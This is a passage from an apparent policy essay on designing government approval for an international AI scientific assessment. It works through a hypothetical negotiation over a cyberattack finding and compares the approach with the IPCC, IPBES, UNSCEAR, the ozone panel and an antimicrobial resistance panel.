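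Approval accounts for much of the six months, but not all. Working Group III sent its draft to governments in November 2021, so their written comments, the authors' revisions and the approval session took about five months. Even without government approval, scientists would need time to review and edit, as the mistakes in the UN panel's hurried first report show.

Waiting for government approval would matter less for some findings than for others. The rate of progress stays useful for longer than the latest score. Studies of employment take a year or two anyway, and the share of the world's languages that AI serves well probably changes slowly. Governments could spend five months approving such findings without making them much less useful. Findings about the capabilities of the newest systems would often describe last year's models by the time governments approved them.

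A fixed calendar is another difficulty. Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought new evidence should trigger updates to risk estimates, for example when a company releases a much more capable model or someone documents a new kind of attack. Bengio's team can do this through its Key Updates, but line-by-line approval would hardly allow it.

### A hypothetical approval

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, lists as a key development that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks. No government has negotiated this finding. In the hypothetical case below, the draft wording, confidence ratings and objections are all invented.

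Suppose that the draft summary reads: "Criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks (high confidence)."

A government's first chance to influence what an AI assessment's summary says about misuse by states would come years before the summary is approved, when delegates approve the outline. If the outline had a heading on "use of AI by states and criminals", one delegation could ask to shorten it to "malicious use". The authors could still write about states, but the delegation could later object that the agreed outline did not mention them.

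In the written comments that follow, a government asks what the evidence is, and the authors reply that most of it consists of security analyses by AI companies, which chose what to publish. They lower the rating to medium confidence and begin the sentence with "AI developers report that". This is an improvement because the reader now knows who is making the claim and that the company has an interest in it.

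In the session, a delegate says that "linked to governments" is undefined and that blaming a state for an attack is a political judgement. She proposes "malicious actors" instead. The authors can't call her wording false, because the chapter describes both criminals and state-linked groups, but they explain that it treats the difference between them as important. Three other delegations support her, including two that regularly accuse each other of hacking. Several more want to keep the original wording, and one wants to name a country, which the authors refuse to do because the chapter's evidence doesn't support naming one.

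If four delegations object to a phrase about government-linked hackers, the chair sends them to a contact group. If the group can't agree, the plenary can delete the sentence or record the objection in a footnote. The footnote might be a stronger threat here than in climate talks, because few governments would want to be known for objecting to such a phrase. But each of the four delegations is less exposed if they object together.

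Suppose the plenary agrees on this sentence after a night of talks: "AI developers report that malicious actors are using AI in cyberattacks (medium confidence)." The sentence is accurate and every government can defend it, but it omits the state-linked groups that the chapter mentions. A minister who reads it will probably think of criminals and call the police, when part of the answer is a matter for diplomats and intelligence services. The groups stay in the chapter, because the vaguer summary does not contradict it and so no rule requires its authors to remove them.

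In this example, most of the benefit from governments' involvement came from their written comments, and the loss came from the session. This is partly due to how the example is built. A delegate could also have noticed the weak evidence during the session, and a government could have asked for "malicious actors" in writing. But the authors could have refused a written request, and anyone could later have read both the request and the refusal.

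### Designs between approval and no approval

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, is the body most similar to the IPCC. Its governments also approve summaries, but Pouget and colleagues describe the scrutiny as typically less detailed. IPBES forms working groups when it needs them, draws on indigenous and local knowledge, and seeks contributions from other interested groups more actively than the IPCC does. Pouget and colleagues say this flexibility made it somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. Ho and colleagues recommend copying the written framework of shared concepts that IPBES prepared at the start. An AI panel would need one, because researchers still sort risks in very different ways. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) mentions a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that lists about 1,600 risks,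 and many of its entries overlap.

The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, gives governments less power than the IPCC does. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR has only 31 member countries and avoids economic questions. The UN's AI panel has still ended up close to this model.

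Scientists have even more control in the Scientific Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They write and review the assessments, usually every four years, and the treaty's members receive them without approving the wording. The treaty also requires members to review their controls on these chemicals in light of the assessments. Because members accepted that duty for all later reports, they have less need to negotiate each one, but an AI panel has no comparable treaty.

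The table compares the main options. Its judgements about speed and buy-in are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections, since nobody has tried most of these designs for AI assessment.

| Option | Speed | Who can block a finding | Likely buy-in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line by line | About five months from the governments' draft to approval | In practice, any persistent government | High among governments that take part, while they stay in office | Treaty decisions reuse global figures; governments removed country figures in Berlin |
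| Section by section | Somewhat faster | Any persistent government, but over passages rather than words | Medium, since governments can disown a particular line | The IPCC uses it for the longer part of Synthesis Reports, and the InterAcademy Council suggested it for summaries |
| Acceptance without editing | One session | A government can hold up only the whole report | Low to medium | Twelve countries attached reservations in 2014, yet a Dutch court had no trouble using a chapter |
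| Written comments answered in public | Weeks or months, with a fixed deadline | Only the authors | Medium, if the replies are serious | The IPCC's archive let reviewers trace the glacier error; neither AI assessment publishes its comments |
| Scientists only | Fastest | Only the authors | Low, unless a treaty obliges its members to use the report | The ozone panel serves such a treaty |
| Two separate documents | One fast, one slow | Governments can block findings only in the slow one | High for the few findings that governments approve | Untested for AI |

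Section-by-section approval keeps the main weakness of the IPCC's procedure, because one government can still hold it up. Acceptance without editing takes little effort, but a government that dislikes a report can refuse to accept it, and news coverage then focuses on the refusal. Publishing comments and replies lets governments be heard without giving them a veto, and Bengio's team could start doing it without anyone's permission.

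Splitting the assessment into two documents would let governments approve some findings without delaying the rest. Scientists would publish a full report on their own schedule. Every few years, governments would negotiate a short list of statements drawn from it, preferably those about findings that change slowly and those a treaty needed. Pouget and colleagues wanted formal links between their two reports, such as a memorandum in which the UN asks for the independent report as an input. They also warned against links so close that a dispute over one report could delay the other.

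Ministers might read only the short list, as has happened with the IPCC's summaries. If governments left a finding out, they would appear to doubt it. Scientists could limit the damage by publishing first and by printing the findings that governments had declined beside the approved list. Governments might refuse to take part on those terms. They also seem to have little reason to negotiate such a list before they have a treaty to use it in.

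### Lessons from the panel on antimicrobial resistance

The designers of a scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance have faced the same choice. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs that used to kill them. In 2025, while the panel was still being planned, Hughes and colleagues collected lessons for its founders from the IPCC. They invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part.

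The participants' main lesson is that people who have to act on an assessment should help make it. Several thought this did not require line-by-line approval, because governments would feel enough ownership if they approved the outline and reviewed the drafts. De Pryck, one of the participants, said this arrangement could leave authors the "last word in terms of recommendations". Another said that officials have to learn the subject to write review comments, which already gives them a sense of ownership. These are the untested opinions of a small group, but they are consistent with the comparisons of IPCC drafts, in which authors made most of the changes after written comments and before the approval session.

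Even approving the outline of an AI assessment could cause trouble if it required consensus, as the IPCC's disputes over outlines and dates show. An AI panel could instead ask for comments on its outline or let a large majority decide.

It is less obvious who has to act on an AI assessment. The IPCC writes mainly for governments, but companies build the AI systems and would carry out many of the safeguards. By the logic of Hughes and colleagues, companies should take part too. They also have a direct interest in how findings about their products are worded. They could comment on drafts under the same rules as governments, with their comments and the authors' replies published.

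Poorer countries need money as well as a formal right to take part. The IPCC's trust fund pays travel costs for delegates and authors from developing countries, but one participant's research found that access alone does not lead to equal participation. The IPCC has no mandate to train people, so it has had to make piecemeal improvements, such as widening the regional spread of its Bureau. The UN's AI panel has a similar gap, because the resolution that stressed capacity-building gave the panel no new money.

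Hughes and colleagues also advise founders to consider which organisation will host a panel, because the host affects which ministry in each government deals with it. Most governments deal with the IPCC through an environment or climate department or a weather service. An AI panel connected to the UN's telecommunications agency would probably hear from digital ministries, while one connected to the Security Council would hear from diplomats and defence officials, who would comment differently on a sentence about state-linked hackers.
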